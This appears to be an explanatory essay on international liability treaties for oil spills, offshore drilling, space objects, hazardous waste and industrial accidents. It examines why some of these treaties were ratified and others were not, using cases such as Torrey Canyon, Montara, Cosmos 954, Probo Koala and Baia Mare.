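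Many in Congress objected that the protocols would override the laws of American states, some of which set no limit on a polluter's liability. The dispute was still unresolved when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The Oil Pollution Act, signed in August 1990, set higher limits than the international ones, removed them for gross negligence and for breaches of federal safety rules, and let individual states go further. It also allowed a federal fund, financed by a tax on oil, to pay up to $1 billion per spill. Tankers kept calling at American ports because no large oil company could do without the American market, so the United States could impose on its own most of what other countries needed a treaty to achieve.

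The American decision ended any realistic hope that the 1984 protocols would take effect. Their thresholds for entry into force had caused an eight-year delay, so in 1992 governments adopted new protocols with largely the same content but lower thresholds of 450 million tonnes of oil and four large tanker fleets. These could take effect without the United States, and did so on 30 May 1996, three and a half years after adoption. According to the dates in the Dutch register, 24 member states all left the 1969 convention on 15 May 1998 to rely on its 1992 version alone.

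By March 2025, 145 states had joined the 1992 Civil Liability Convention. IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 123 members of the 1992 Fund, including Solomon Islands, which formally joins in November 2026. The United States is only an observer, and China's membership covers only Hong Kong.

### One spill under today's rules

The limits rose again by about half in 2003, after the *Erika* spill off Brittany in 1999. IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025) sets out the current formula. The owner of a tanker of up to 5,000 gross tons is liable for at most 4.51 million SDRs. Each further ton adds 631 SDRs, up to a total of 89.77 million. An owner who caused the damage on purpose, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably happen, loses the right to any limit.

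The *Torrey Canyon* measured 61,263 gross tons, according to i-law's *International Maritime Conventions Volume III*. The same ship today would have a limit of

4,510,000 + 631 × (61,263 − 5,000) ≈ 40 million SDRs,

or about $53 million at the exchange rate of March 2025. The $16 million that Britain and France reportedly spent in 1967 comes to roughly $150 million in present prices. The owner's insurer would pay the first $53 million and the 1992 Fund the other $100 million or so. Both governments would recover all their reasonable costs without having to find a sister ship.

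After a worse spill, the compensation available depends heavily on which treaties the coastal state has joined. The 1992 Fund brings total compensation up to 203 million SDRs, about $270 million. A Supplementary Fund, which started in 2005 and is open to any member of the 1992 Fund, raises that limit to 750 million SDRs, almost $1 billion. The table is for a spill in which the same tanker causes 500 million SDRs of damage, about $664 million.

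| Payer (million SDRs) | State in the Civil Liability Convention only | State also in the 1992 Fund | State also in the Supplementary Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipowner's insurer | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1992 Fund | 0 | 163 | 163 |
| Supplementary Fund | 0 | 0 | 297 |
| Left unpaid | 460 | 297 | 0 |

In the middle column, each victim would receive about 41% of an accepted claim. In the right-hand column, the oil receivers would at first pay 460 million SDRs and the shipowner 40 million. To correct this imbalance, shipowners' insurers introduced two voluntary agreements in 2006. Under TOPIA, the owner refunds half of what the Supplementary Fund pays, which is about 149 million SDRs in this example. Under STOPIA, owners of smaller tankers refund the 1992 Fund up to a total of 20 million SDRs. STOPIA had 7,814 ships entered in November 2025, according to CMI's *International Maritime Organization.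 The IOPC Funds* (2025). Private agreements can adjust how a treaty divides the cost without another diplomatic conference.

The Supplementary Fund has only 34 members. One likely reason is that it treats every member state as receiving at least a million tonnes of oil a year. If a country's importers receive less, its government must pay the levy on the shortfall, whereas the 1992 Fund requires no contributions from governments. The cost so far has been tiny because no spill has yet required the Supplementary Fund to pay compensation. At the rate of its last levy, in 2017, a government responsible for the full million tonnes would have owed about £1,500. The possibility of a much larger bill after a disaster may still deter finance ministries, or they may think that 203 million SDRs is enough.

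The 1992 Fund also costs the oil industry little. For 2024 it charged £63 million for administration and three recent spills, or about 4.2 pence per tonne of oil. A refinery that received 10 million tonnes would have paid roughly £420,000 on oil worth about $5 billion.

Victims use the system. In February 2023 the small tanker *Princess Empress* sank off the Philippine island of Mindoro and polluted a coast where many families live by fishing. By November 2025 the fund and the ship's insurer had assessed 38,930 claims, paid 34,063 and rejected 3,512, according to ISCO's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings* (2025). Pursuing that many claims against a single shipowner in an ordinary court could have taken decades.

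The system's weak point is tankers without proper insurance. The fund's director has warned about the growth of the "dark fleet", old ships with obscure owners that often carry sanctioned oil. In February 2024 the *Gulfstream* leaked oil off Trinidad and Tobago, which prompted guidance for governments on investigating spills from ships with unclear registration or insurance. Victims can still claim from the fund, but oil receivers then have to cover the shipowner's share too. If this happened often, they might become less willing to finance the system.

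States later extended the tanker model to chemical cargoes, with far more difficulty.

### The seabed convention that nobody ratified

Offshore oil wells can cause much the same damage as tankers. By the mid-1970s companies were drilling across the North Sea, and the countries around it began to negotiate a convention on spills from wells. The companies again acted first, concluding the Offshore Pollution Liability Agreement (OPOL) on 4 September 1974, which took effect on 1 May 1975 (i-law, *Offshore Pollution Liability Agreement*).

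Under OPOL, an operator accepts strict liability for spills from its installations, and the agreement guarantees payment up to a fixed limit. CMI's *Offshore activities* (2018), a questionnaire from the international association of maritime lawyers, puts the limit at $250 million per incident. OPOL was meant as a stopgap until the convention entered into force, much like TOVALOP for tankers.

Nine states took part in the conference that adopted the convention, which opened for signature in London on 1 May 1977. It needed only four ratifications, according to the Centre for International Law's *1977 Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage*. Six of the nine states signed (West Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom), but Belgium, Denmark and France did not. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *UK Depositary Status List* lists no ratifications.

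Doeker and Gehring explain that the convention would not have left victims better off. Victims could already choose between a claim under national law and a claim under OPOL, which was quick and easy but had a cap on compensation. To ratify, a government would have had to pass legislation that gave its citizens roughly what they already had.

The treaty's terms were another obstacle. They capped the operator's liability but let each state set a higher limit, or no limit, for installations in its own waters. Governments that wanted strict rules could adopt them at home without a treaty, and companies were not guaranteed the uniform cap that might have led them to support the treaty.

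But TOVALOP and CRISTAL had also paid victims, and states still ratified the tanker conventions, so a private substitute cannot by itself explain the failure in 1977. The important difference is that tankers move. One owned in Bermuda and registered in Liberia can pollute a coast it was only passing, and the coastal state has little control over it beforehand. A drilling rig stays in one place, so the government that licenses it can require insurance or OPOL membership before drilling begins. The North Sea states also knew one another's operators and had similar laws. Most of them produced oil or hoped to, so each was as likely to cause a spill as to suffer one.

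OPOL could therefore cover the relevant companies in a way that TOVALOP never could. The gap remained in seas where no such agreement existed.

### Montara, Deepwater Horizon and Indonesia's request

The Indonesian seaweed farmers who won a settlement over the Montara blow-out of 2009 had to go to an Australian court because no convention covered them. In September 2010, Indonesia asked the IMO's Legal Committee for a worldwide treaty on oil damage from offshore drilling, in its *Proposal to add a new work programme item to address liability* (2010).

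Oil slicks and sheen had spread over 5,800 square miles and entered Indonesian waters. Indonesia reported that its laboratories had traced oil there to Montara, and that fish catches and seaweed harvests had fallen. Nearly everything in the proposal came from the tanker conventions: strict liability, compulsory insurance, direct claims against insurers, channelling of liability to the operator, and possibly a fund. Indonesia wanted the text finished by 2013 and in force by 2015.

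The timing seemed favourable because the Deepwater Horizon rig had exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers and releasing about 4 million barrels of oil. Indonesia pointed out that BP might be able to pay for such a disaster but a smaller company might not. In November 2010 the committee supported the idea in principle. Delegates in favour said that oil pollution "knows no borders" and that no other international forum was better placed to deal with it, according to IMO's *Legal Committee (LEG)* (2010).

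Support in principle did not last. The IMO had to extend its strategic plan to offshore oil and gas before it could take up the subject. By April 2012 the United Kingdom, Norway, the United States, Canada and others had blocked that change, as the Norwegian environmental group Bellona reported in *Arctic shipping expands as Chinese and Korean transit ambitions collide* (2012). The Legal Committee concluded that there was no compelling need for a convention and recommended regional and bilateral agreements.

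Denmark joined Indonesia in leading the remaining work. In April 2015 they chaired a meeting of 33 countries that drafted guidance for states wishing to negotiate such agreements, according to Maritime Professional's *Transboundary Oil Pollution Debated in IMO* (2015). Indonesia later presented guidance on liability and compensation as an information paper, which requires no decision from the committee. Governments were free to ignore this guidance, whereas the original request had been for a treaty with a compensation fund. In 2018 Indonesia also signed a memorandum with Australia on oil pollution across their border (Taufan, 2019).

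The committee argued for smaller agreements because a blow-out usually threatens only the country that licensed the well and perhaps one or two neighbours, which can write rules that suit their own waters. But the neighbour at risk has to persuade the licensing country to accept new obligations, and it may have little to offer in return. A 1996 oil spill agreement between Australia and Indonesia led Australia to notify Indonesia of the Montara blow-out, but it gave the farmers no way to claim.

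Deepwater Horizon was a much larger disaster, but it created little demand for a treaty. Almost all the damage was in the United States, where victims could sue a company with enormous assets in American courts. Under the Oil Pollution Act, BP could have tried to limit its liability for economic losses and damage to natural resources to $75 million, on top of the clean-up costs. It gave up that limit under heavy political pressure and eventually spent more than $65 billion on the disaster. The United States could tighten its own drilling rules, and a treaty would not have increased what its citizens received.

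The Montara spill caused the kind of loss that a treaty is meant to cover, but the loss fell on Indonesia, which had little leverage. After the *Torrey Canyon* spill, Britain had influence over shipping and insurance, and coastal states could threaten to keep tankers out of their waters. Indonesia could make no similar threat over a well in Australian waters. The states that opposed Indonesia's proposal had large offshore industries, and a treaty would have imposed new duties on them mainly for the benefit of foreigners.

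The industry had no reason to overrule them, because national governments provided its licences, insurance and access to the seabed, and no coastal state elsewhere could take these away. Even Denmark's support did not persuade Britain and Norway, which had signed the 1977 convention but left it unratified for more than thirty years.

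## Space objects, where states accepted liability themselves

Governments made themselves liable, with no upper limit, for damage caused by rockets and satellites, whereas in the nuclear and tanker conventions they placed liability on operators and shipowners. The Space Liability Convention opened for signature on 29 March 1972 and entered into force on 1 September that year, faster than any other liability convention. By the end of November 2024, 100 states had ratified it, according to Li's *Autonomizing Outer Space* (2025), an American law review article.

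### How a claim works

The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972) places liability on the "launching state", which is any state that launches an object, procures its launch, or whose territory or facility is used for the launch. One rocket can therefore have several launching states. Each is liable for the whole damage, and a state that pays can seek a contribution from the others.

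The launching state is absolutely liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, without the nuclear treaties' exceptions for war and natural disaster. It can reduce what it owes only by proving that the claimant's side caused the damage on purpose or through gross negligence. If its satellite damages another state's spacecraft in orbit, it is liable only when it, or someone for whom it is responsible, was at fault.

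Compensation must put victims back in the position they would have been in without the accident. There is no cap, no compulsory insurance and no compensation fund.

Only states can claim under the convention. If debris destroys a farmer's barn, his government must present the claim through diplomatic channels, normally within a year. The farmer can instead sue in the launching state's courts, but his government cannot then claim for the same loss.

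If the two governments have not settled after a year of talks, either can demand a three-member claims commission. A launching state cannot block the commission by refusing to appoint a member, because the chairman then decides alone. But the award is binding only if both governments have agreed to be bound. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith. The commission must publish the award, so any refusal to pay would be public.

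### A promise made in a security settlement

The United States and the Soviet Union did not want to extend the arms race into space, and serious talks on a legal regime began in a UN committee in 1962. The Soviet Union wanted to agree on general principles, while the United States wanted to deal with liability. They decided to do both, according to Doeker and Gehring.

The principles became the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Its Article VI makes each state responsible for all its national activities in space, including those of private companies, and Article VII makes launching states liable for damage. Li traces the rule on companies to a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to allow private companies. Under the compromise, companies could take part if a state authorised them and took responsibility for their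 activities.

Doeker and Gehring argue that this setting explains why states accepted liability themselves. Private institutions had promoted a scheme like the nuclear one, but governments never seriously discussed it, and even the United States proposed state liability. Governments cared more about controlling what went into orbit than about how to divide the cost of accidents.

States still took years to negotiate the cost. Li describes almost a decade of talks in which the Soviet Union avoided dealing directly with the United States and used Hungary as an intermediary. India hosted informal meetings, and Austria worked out some of the details. Doeker and Gehring found practically no discussion of whether liability needed to be absolute, but Li lists the need to prove fault among the four main issues, along with the amount of compensation. The delegates may have cared more about the economics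 than the security explanation suggests.

The treaty was a good deal for everyone else. Only a few rich countries seemed likely to launch anything, and the rest saw themselves as possible victims. By ratifying, they gained claims against the launching states and took on almost no liability. The treaty needed only five ratifications, from any states, to enter into force. Bulgaria and Mali were among the first to ratify, according to the UN's registered copy of the *Convention on the international liability for damage caused by space objects* (1972), while the United States did so only in October 1973. The quick entry into force therefore shows how little most members risked by joining, and only the superpowers' ratifications need explaining.

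### Cosmos 954

On 24 January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, fell out of orbit and broke up over western Canada, scattering debris across parts of the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. The Soviet government had given no warning. That day the Soviet ambassador said that the reactor was designed to be completely destroyed on re-entry and that any pollution would be insignificant. He offered to send specialists, but the Canadians said they urgently needed answers to their questions about the satellite.

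All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, and some were dangerous enough to kill. The search and clean-up lasted until October and cost almost C$14 million, according to the Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70. Li explains that Canada left out costs it would have had anyway because it read the convention's compensation rule narrowly.

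The Soviet Union admitted that the satellite was its own, and Canada did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless. Canada did have to show "damage", which the convention defines as death, injury, harm to health, or loss of or damage to property. The debris had injured nobody, but Canada argued that radioactive fragments had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use, and that it had been obliged to clean up to prevent further harm. It also relied on the Outer Space Treaty and argued that the satellite's intrusion violated its sovereignty under general international law.

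The two governments reached a tentative deal in November 1980 after three rounds of talks, as Cohen reported in *Canada settles with Russia for satellite crash* (1981). They signed it on 2 April 1981. The Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, just under half the claim and about a fifth of what Canada had spent.

The settlement has three short articles, none of which mentions the convention or says that the Soviet Union was legally liable. The payment was "in full and final settlement of all matters connected with the disintegration" of the satellite. The case therefore left open whether clean-up costs count as damage under the convention, and the two governments never set up a claims commission that might have decided the question.

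The convention still seems to have helped Canada get compensation. After Chernobyl, where no convention applied, the Soviet Union paid nothing for damage abroad. The comparison is imperfect because the Chernobyl claims would have been enormous, while the C$3 million Canada received was a small sum to pay to end a diplomatic dispute.

### One claim in more than fifty years

No state appears to have formally invoked the convention since Canada's claim over Cosmos 954. Li could find no other formal claim up to November 2024, and Orbital Radar's *Liability Convention (1972)*, a glossary entry reviewed in September 2026, still reports only one.

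States do not always make a claim when space debris lands on their territory. The Irish Times' *Watch the skies* (2026) reports that in December 2024 a metal ring from a rocket, taller than a man and heavier than a horse, landed in farmland at Mukuku in Kenya. It took months to establish that the ring came from a French rocket that had launched an American television satellite sixteen years earlier. Villagers said the impact had cracked the walls of their houses, but Kenya made no formal claim against France, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Tuny vesmírného odpadu míří k Zemi. Ne vždycky skončí neškodně v moři*.

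On those facts, the villagers' case looks stronger than Canada's was. France would have been absolutely liable for the cracked walls, and nobody would have had to argue about whether a clean-up counted as damage. But the villagers could not bring a claim themselves, and their government may have thought that a few damaged houses did not justify a dispute with France. The one-year limit for claims, which runs from when the launching state is identified, has probably expired. A low number of claims therefore does not show that space objects cause little damage.

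### Security or a small expected bill

Doeker and Gehring conclude that states accept full liability themselves only where military and political concerns outweigh economic ones. This explains well why states, rather than companies, have to pay. Each superpower wanted the other to answer for everything launched under its authority, which private insurance would not have achieved.

Security concerns do less to explain why states accepted liability without a cap. Such concerns can just as easily make governments refuse liability, as when the superpowers rejected the nuclear ships convention because it covered warships. The space convention makes no exception for military satellites, yet both superpowers joined it. One difference is that the other liability conventions send claims to national courts, while under the space convention a superpower could decline to pay an award it disliked.

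The alternative reading is that the superpowers accepted unlimited liability because they expected few claims. Launches were rare, and most falling objects burn up or land in the sea. The rule for accidents in orbit, where launching states agreed to pay only if they were at fault, also fits this reading. Only launching states have spacecraft there, so they were the likely claimants as well as the likely defendants.

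Recent British policy follows this reasoning. Britain is liable under the space treaties for damage by objects that its companies launch, and requires the companies to reimburse it, normally up to €60 million. In September 2026 it announced plans to lower that limit for satellite operators that meet certain security and sustainability criteria, in some cases to zero. It will also waive the liability of companies that launch lunar or satellite-servicing missions before the end of 2030. The UK Space Agency's *Written ministerial statement on laying the departmental minute* puts the expected cost to taxpayers at about £700,000 a year, plus £900,000 a year if an operator applies to license a large constellation. The government expects to pay nothing in almost every year, and notes that nobody has ever claimed for damage by a British-licensed space object.

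That evidence concerns a government in 2026, which has half a century of experience and is dealing mainly with operations in orbit, where Britain pays only if it is at fault. None of the accounts of the negotiations quotes a delegate in 1972 saying that claims would be rare. Even rare claims could be large, since a single rocket could fall on a city.

The two readings are compatible because they explain different parts of the treaty. Security concerns explain why the treaty made states liable. The lack of a cap on liability is easier to understand if the superpowers expected few claims and knew that nobody could force them to pay. This second explanation is inferred from the treaty's terms and later practice, and the evidence for it is weaker.

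### Private rockets and more debris

If states accepted unlimited liability because they expected its costs to be low, growth in spaceflight will test their willingness to keep accepting it. More than 300 rockets lifted off in 2025, nearly four times as many as a decade earlier. The US Space Force issued alerts for almost 820 objects re-entering the atmosphere, compared with 110 a decade earlier. SpaceX alone has more than 10,000 satellites in orbit and has applied to launch a million more.

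The Irish Times also cites a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration that estimated that by 2035 debris from SpaceX satellites could kill or injure someone every two years. SpaceX disputed the study and said its satellites burned up completely. After a piece of its hardware turned up on a Canadian farm in 2024, the company acknowledged that about 5 per cent of the mass of some satellites may survive re-entry. The only person known to have been hit so far, a woman in Oklahoma in the 1990s, was not seriously hurt.

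The danger to aircraft is more immediate. Three of the five test flights of SpaceX's Starship rocket in 2025 ended in unexpected explosions, and two of those dropped burning debris over busy air routes, according to a ProPublica investigation that Salon republished as *We're too close to the debris* (2026). One plane with 283 people aboard ran so low on fuel that its pilot declared an emergency and crossed a debris zone to reach an airport. SpaceX wants to launch Starship up to 76 times a year from Florida. ProPublica's *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship* reports that the FAA has refused to release the company's estimates of where the debris fell.

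If debris from such a flight brought down a foreign airliner, the United States would owe full compensation to the foreign victims' governments, even if SpaceX had caused the accident. American passengers would have no claim under the convention, which excludes the launching state's own nationals. Airlines that only diverted flights would probably get nothing, because delay and extra fuel don't count as injury or property damage.

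In orbit, the difficulty is proving fault. The convention sets no standard of care, so it is unclear what a careful satellite operator must do. Li adds that satellites steered by AI make this harder to settle, because a state could argue that it breached no duty when software chose the manoeuvre. Many debris fragments are also too small to trace to an owner. *From debris mitigation to orbital sustainability* (Turnock, 2026) cites the European Space Agency's finding that collisions would keep adding debris even if all launches stopped.

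The fault rule would also apply to accidents on the Moon, where NASA plans to land a nuclear reactor by 2030. EJIL: Talk!'s *Nuclear Liability Beyond Earth* (2026) argues that neither the space treaties nor the nuclear conventions settle who would pay if the reactor caused an accident.

Ely Sandler of the Harvard Kennedy School has proposed annual conferences of governments to update space law step by step, including liability rules that would give companies a financial reason not to pollute orbit. He notes in *Can current space law handle the new space age?* that states signed the existing treaties when "basically only the United States and the Soviet Union could go to space". Amendments to the convention take effect only once a majority of its members have accepted them, and they bind only the states that accept them. Countries that never launch could supply that majority while the launching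 states kept the old rules.

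## Hazardous waste and industrial accidents, three treaties that industry did not need

Nuclear suppliers, tanker owners and the two superpowers each had their own reasons to accept a liability convention. Between 1993 and 2003, governments wrote three more, mainly for the victims of pollution. These treaties cover dangerous activities in general, shipments of hazardous waste, and industrial accidents that pollute shared rivers. Chemical plants, waste traders and mines could stay in business without them, and none has entered into force.

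| Treaty | Signatures | Ratifications | Ratifications needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugano Convention, 1993 | 9 | 0 | 3, at least two from Council of Europe members |
| Basel Protocol, 1999 | 13 | 12 | 20 |
| Kyiv Protocol, 2003 | 24 | 1 | 16 |

The figures for the two protocols come from their depositary, the United Nations, in *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation for Damage* and *Protocol on Civil Liability and Compensation for Damage*, the latter as of March 2026. For Lugano, whose depositary is the Council of Europe, the signatures and the absence of ratifications come from the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Convention on Civil Liability for damage*, as of February 2026. The threshold comes from the treaty text published by the Council of Europe (1993).

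### A convention for almost any dangerous activity

Earlier conventions each dealt with one industry. The Lugano Convention, which experts from the Council of Europe's 27 member states drafted between 1987 and 1992, covered anyone who professionally produced, handled, stored, used or discharged a dangerous substance. It also covered genetically modified organisms, microbes and waste sites. A substance qualified automatically if European labelling rules classed it as harmful, corrosive or merely irritant. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Civil Liability for Damage* (1993), a court could add any other substance that posed a significant risk. A dry cleaner could therefore face the same strict liability as a refinery, and neither could know in advance every substance that might make it liable.

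The definition of damage was just as wide, and the environment included the landscape and cultural heritage. If pollution spoiled the surroundings of a hotel, the owner could claim for lost guests even if the hotel itself was unharmed. Victims could sue up to thirty years after an incident, and environmental groups could ask a court to order a clean-up. The convention limited compensation for harm to nature itself to lost profits and the cost of reasonable restoration, but it did not cap the operator's total liability.

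The convention let each state decide which operators needed insurance or other financial security, and how much. The drafters expected the insurance market to develop after the convention entered into force, as the risks became better known. Insurance for oil tankers, by contrast, had developed before the liability convention that covered them.

Insurers had doubts about much narrower rules than those in the Lugano Convention. In a 1992 lecture, published as Sellschopp (1993) in *Topical Issues Concerning Environmental Liability and its Insurance*, a board member of the reinsurer Munich Re discussed Germany's new environmental liability law. The law listed 96 types of installation and capped liability at 160 million marks for injuries and another 160 million for property damage. Sellschopp said the market could not provide compulsory cover of 160 million marks, and that even 10 or 20 million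 could cause serious difficulty for gradual pollution. Insurers have an interest in describing risks as uninsurable, and the German companies did design a policy for the new law. But that law had a closed list of installations and a liability cap, which the Lugano Convention lacked.

### What governments gave as their reasons

In 2001 the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which covers all of Europe and North America, asked governments why they had not joined the convention. Eleven replied, and UNECE's *Responses to the Questionnaire on the Convention on Civil Liability for Damage* (2001) contains their answers.

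Austria, Greece and Spain were waiting for the European Union to settle its own position. Norway had consulted its institutions in 1993, and several advised it to wait for the EU and its Nordic neighbours. Norwegian insurers said cover would be hard to obtain. Sweden saw no absolute obstacle but preferred its own system, in which a compulsory insurance scheme paid for old damage that victims could no longer sue over. Switzerland wanted to reform its domestic law first. Croatia thought the Council of Europe had promoted the convention so little that hardly anyone knew of it.

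Britain had abstained when the Council voted on the text. It complained that the definitions were vague, that the convention did not exclude trivial damage, and that operators might have to restore a site whatever the cost. It also objected to joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover the whole loss from any one of several polluters.

Lugano covered accidents within a country as well as across borders. Spain called this an obstacle, Britain said it would disrupt existing rules, and Switzerland said it would require several significant changes to national law. A government would have had to rewrite much of its accident law to help a few foreign victims.

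Governments gave these answers in an official questionnaire, and might have preferred not to write that their chemical companies opposed the treaty. Austria came closest to saying so when it remarked that a more precise definition of environmental damage would probably overcome some of industry's reservations. *Beyond the Liability Wall* (Sachs, 2008) lists more general causes of non-ratification, including onerous terms, which fits these replies, and conflicts between rich and poor states, which the replies do not mention.

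The industry would have lost little without the convention. A chemical plant operated under a national licence and sold its products under existing trade rules, and no neighbouring country was threatening to exclude those products for lack of a liability treaty. Companies with plants in several countries might have welcomed uniform rules, but Lugano let every state keep laws more generous to victims, so the rules would still have varied.

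### The EU writes its own rules

In a white paper of February 2000, the European Commission rejected the option of joining Lugano and chose to prepare a directive instead, as Britain's reply to UNECE noted. It made sense for EU members to wait, because Article 25 of Lugano required them to apply European rules among themselves wherever such rules existed, and a government that ratified early risked changing its law twice.

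The EU adopted the Environmental Liability Directive in April 2004. It works mainly through public authorities. If a factory pollutes a river, the authority can require the operator to clean it up, or do the work itself and charge the operator. Operators are strictly liable for a closed list of activities that EU law already regulated. For other activities, they are liable only for damage to protected species and habitats, and only if they were at fault.

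The directive gives private victims no right to compensation. The hotel owner who could have claimed for lost guests under Lugano, or a neighbour made ill by the fumes, must rely on national law. The directive allowed Lugano to apply to those claims, even between EU members, but no government ratified it.

The directive also dropped compulsory insurance. i-law's *Insurers face tougher EU environmental bill* reported that heavy lobbying by insurers and other businesses had at one stage failed to remove it from the plans. The final text only asks governments to encourage a market for cover, although some have since made cover compulsory in their own countries. Businesses also escaped two of the features that had made Lugano expensive: claims from private victims and an open-ended list of activities.

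### Waste shipments and the missing fund

The Basel Convention of 1989 governs international shipments of hazardous waste and requires the exporting side to notify the importing country and obtain its consent. Developing countries, which had found toxic waste from Europe on their territory in the 1980s, also wanted a way to make someone pay for the damage. After six years of talks, governments adopted a liability protocol in December 1999.

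Under the Basel Protocol, whoever notified the authorities of a shipment, usually the exporter, is strictly liable until the disposer takes possession of the waste, when strict liability passes to the disposer. An exporter can therefore end its strict liability by delivering the waste to a company with few assets. Anyone who breaks the convention's rules or acts carelessly remains liable without a cap, but the victim must prove the breach or carelessness.

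States may cap the strict liability, but not below the protocol's minimums. For an exporter, the minimum is 1 million SDRs for a shipment of up to 5 tonnes and rises in steps to 30 million for the largest shipments. For a disposer, it is 2 million per incident. Both must carry insurance or other security for at least these amounts.

Developing countries, notably African ones, wanted a compensation fund for cases where the polluter had disappeared or could not pay. The industrial countries that exported most of the waste refused. As a compromise, the final text refers to existing mechanisms, and the conference allowed a trust fund for technical cooperation to help with emergencies in the interim. That trust fund depended largely on voluntary contributions, unlike the oil funds.

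Of the 13 states that signed the protocol, only Colombia ratified it. The other eleven members joined later without having signed, and seven of them are African: Botswana, both Congos, Ethiopia, Ghana, Liberia and Togo. No European country joined, and most African countries stayed out, including many that had wanted a liability treaty. Ten of the twelve members had joined by 2009. The most recent, the State of Palestine, joined in 2019, and Overheid.nl's *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation for Damage* still listed the same twelve members in May 2026.

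The protocol's membership rules help explain the African absences. If only the importing state has joined, the protocol applies only after the disposer has taken possession of the waste. A West African government that ratified without the exporting countries would have imposed strict liability and compulsory insurance on its own disposal companies and gained no claim against a European exporter. Many developing countries also preferred to keep the waste out. African states had agreed on an import ban in 1991. In 1995 the Basel Convention's members adopted an amendment banning exports from rich countries to poorer ones, and it took effect in 2019.

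This explanation is an inference from the treaty's terms. The depositary's record contains only one declaration about costs, which Chile made when it signed in December 2000. Chile, which never ratified the treaty, declared that exporters could still negotiate with importers over who paid for the insurance.

Waste companies had no reason to press their governments to ratify the protocol. They could ship waste legally once the importing country consented, and the protocol would have added insurance costs without opening any new markets.

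In August 2006, the tanker *Probo Koala* unloaded toxic waste in Ivory Coast, and contractors dumped it around the city of Abidjan. Tens of thousands of people sought medical help. The London office of the oil trader Trafigura had chartered the ship, and the case went before British and Dutch courts, as Otero García-Castrillón describes in *International Litigation Trends in Environmental Liability*. Without admitting liability, Trafigura paid the Ivorian government about $200 million in 2007 and some 30,000 claimants in the London case about £30 million in 2009.

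For this cargo of roughly 500 tonnes, the Basel Protocol would have let a state cap strict liability at 6 million SDRs (about $8 million). To recover more, the victims would have had to prove fault. Lawyers also disputed whether the Basel rules covered waste produced on board a ship. The victims did better under ordinary law because the defendant was rich and had an office in London. Few victims of waste dumping can count on that, yet Ivory Coast has not joined the protocol. Britain has signed but not ratified it, and the Netherlands has done neither.

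### Baia Mare and the Kyiv Protocol

The cyanide spill at Baia Mare in January 2000 seemed to provide what the other two treaties had lacked, a recent and costly accident that crossed a border and left Hungary unable to collect from the bankrupt companies behind it. European governments already had two conventions from 1992, one on shared waters and one on industrial accidents, that called for liability rules. In July 2001 the members of both conventions agreed in Geneva to negotiate a joint protocol.

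Negotiators finished the protocol in less than two years. Twenty-two states, including Hungary and Romania, signed it in Kyiv on 21 May 2003, and Poland and Austria signed later that year. Only Hungary has ratified it, in June 2004.

The protocol would have addressed much of what went wrong for Hungary. It makes the operator of a hazardous installation, including a dam that holds mining waste, strictly liable for cross-border damage. Victims can sue where they suffered the damage, and other members must enforce the judgment. Above all, the operator must have financial security.

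The drafters also avoided two of Lugano's main weaknesses. They limited the protocol to accidents with cross-border effects on shared waters, and its annexes set caps on liability and the minimum quantities of dangerous substances to which it applies. States still did not ratify it, which suggests that Lugano's vague wording was only part of its problem.

One difficulty was that few governments had suffered anything similar. In replies that UNECE collected a year after the spill, Spain reported no recent industrial accident with effects abroad, Norway recalled no major incident in decades, and Greece recalled none apart from some oil pollution at sea. Hungary had an obvious interest in the protocol because it lies downstream of most of its neighbours. An upstream country would have taken on new duties towards foreigners and received little in return, unless it was also at risk from a country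 further up the river.

EU membership also gave Hungary and Romania one of the protocol's main attractions. Hungary joined in May 2004 and Romania in January 2007, and since then a Hungarian victim of a Romanian mine has been able to sue in either country and have the judgment enforced in the other. In 2006 the EU adopted a directive on mining waste that limited the cyanide in storage ponds and required mines to set money aside for restoring the site. It also brought mining waste under the Environmental Liability Directive's strict regime. These rules did not require insurance for claims by fishermen or other private victims, so a bankruptcy like Aurul's could still leave them unpaid.

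The mining companies needed nothing from the protocol. Aurul's plant reopened within months of the spill. Hungary, like Indonesia after the Montara spill, had little leverage over a company operating in another country.

The governments' own reasons for not ratifying are harder to establish than with Lugano. Only Belgium and Denmark attached statements to their signatures, and both statements were about which of their territories were covered. EU membership also does not explain why Ukraine, Moldova, Georgia and Armenia, which signed but remain outside the EU, have not ratified. For them, the cost of new insurance rules and their neighbours' failure to join may have mattered more.

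Governments responded to Baia Mare with laws they could pass without waiting for other continents or reluctant neighbours to ratify a treaty. After a warehouse fire at Schweizerhalle in Switzerland polluted the Rhine in 1986, public outcry had likewise led Germany to write the national liability law that Sellschopp discussed.

### Whether an unratified treaty can still shape national law

Defenders of these treaties reply that ratification is too narrow a measure of success, because a government can copy rules such as strict liability or compulsory insurance into national law without joining the treaty. Sachs likewise argues that norms against cross-border environmental damage can spread outside treaties and strengthen liability principles.

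In 1994, at parliament's request, the Austrian government prepared to ratify Lugano and drafted a national law that closely followed the convention. In 2001 it told UNECE that it had postponed both projects until the EU finished its discussions. The EU chose a different model, and in 2009 Austria passed a federal act to implement the EU directive. Public authorities enforce that act, rather than private victims.

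Evidence from one country is not conclusive, and a treaty may influence judges or officials without changing legislation. But a resemblance between a treaty and a national law is weak evidence of influence. Greece had strict liability for environmental damage in a 1986 law, and Germany's law took effect in 1991, both before the 1993 Lugano Convention. Lugano's drafters may have borrowed from national laws as much as national lawmakers borrowed from Lugano.

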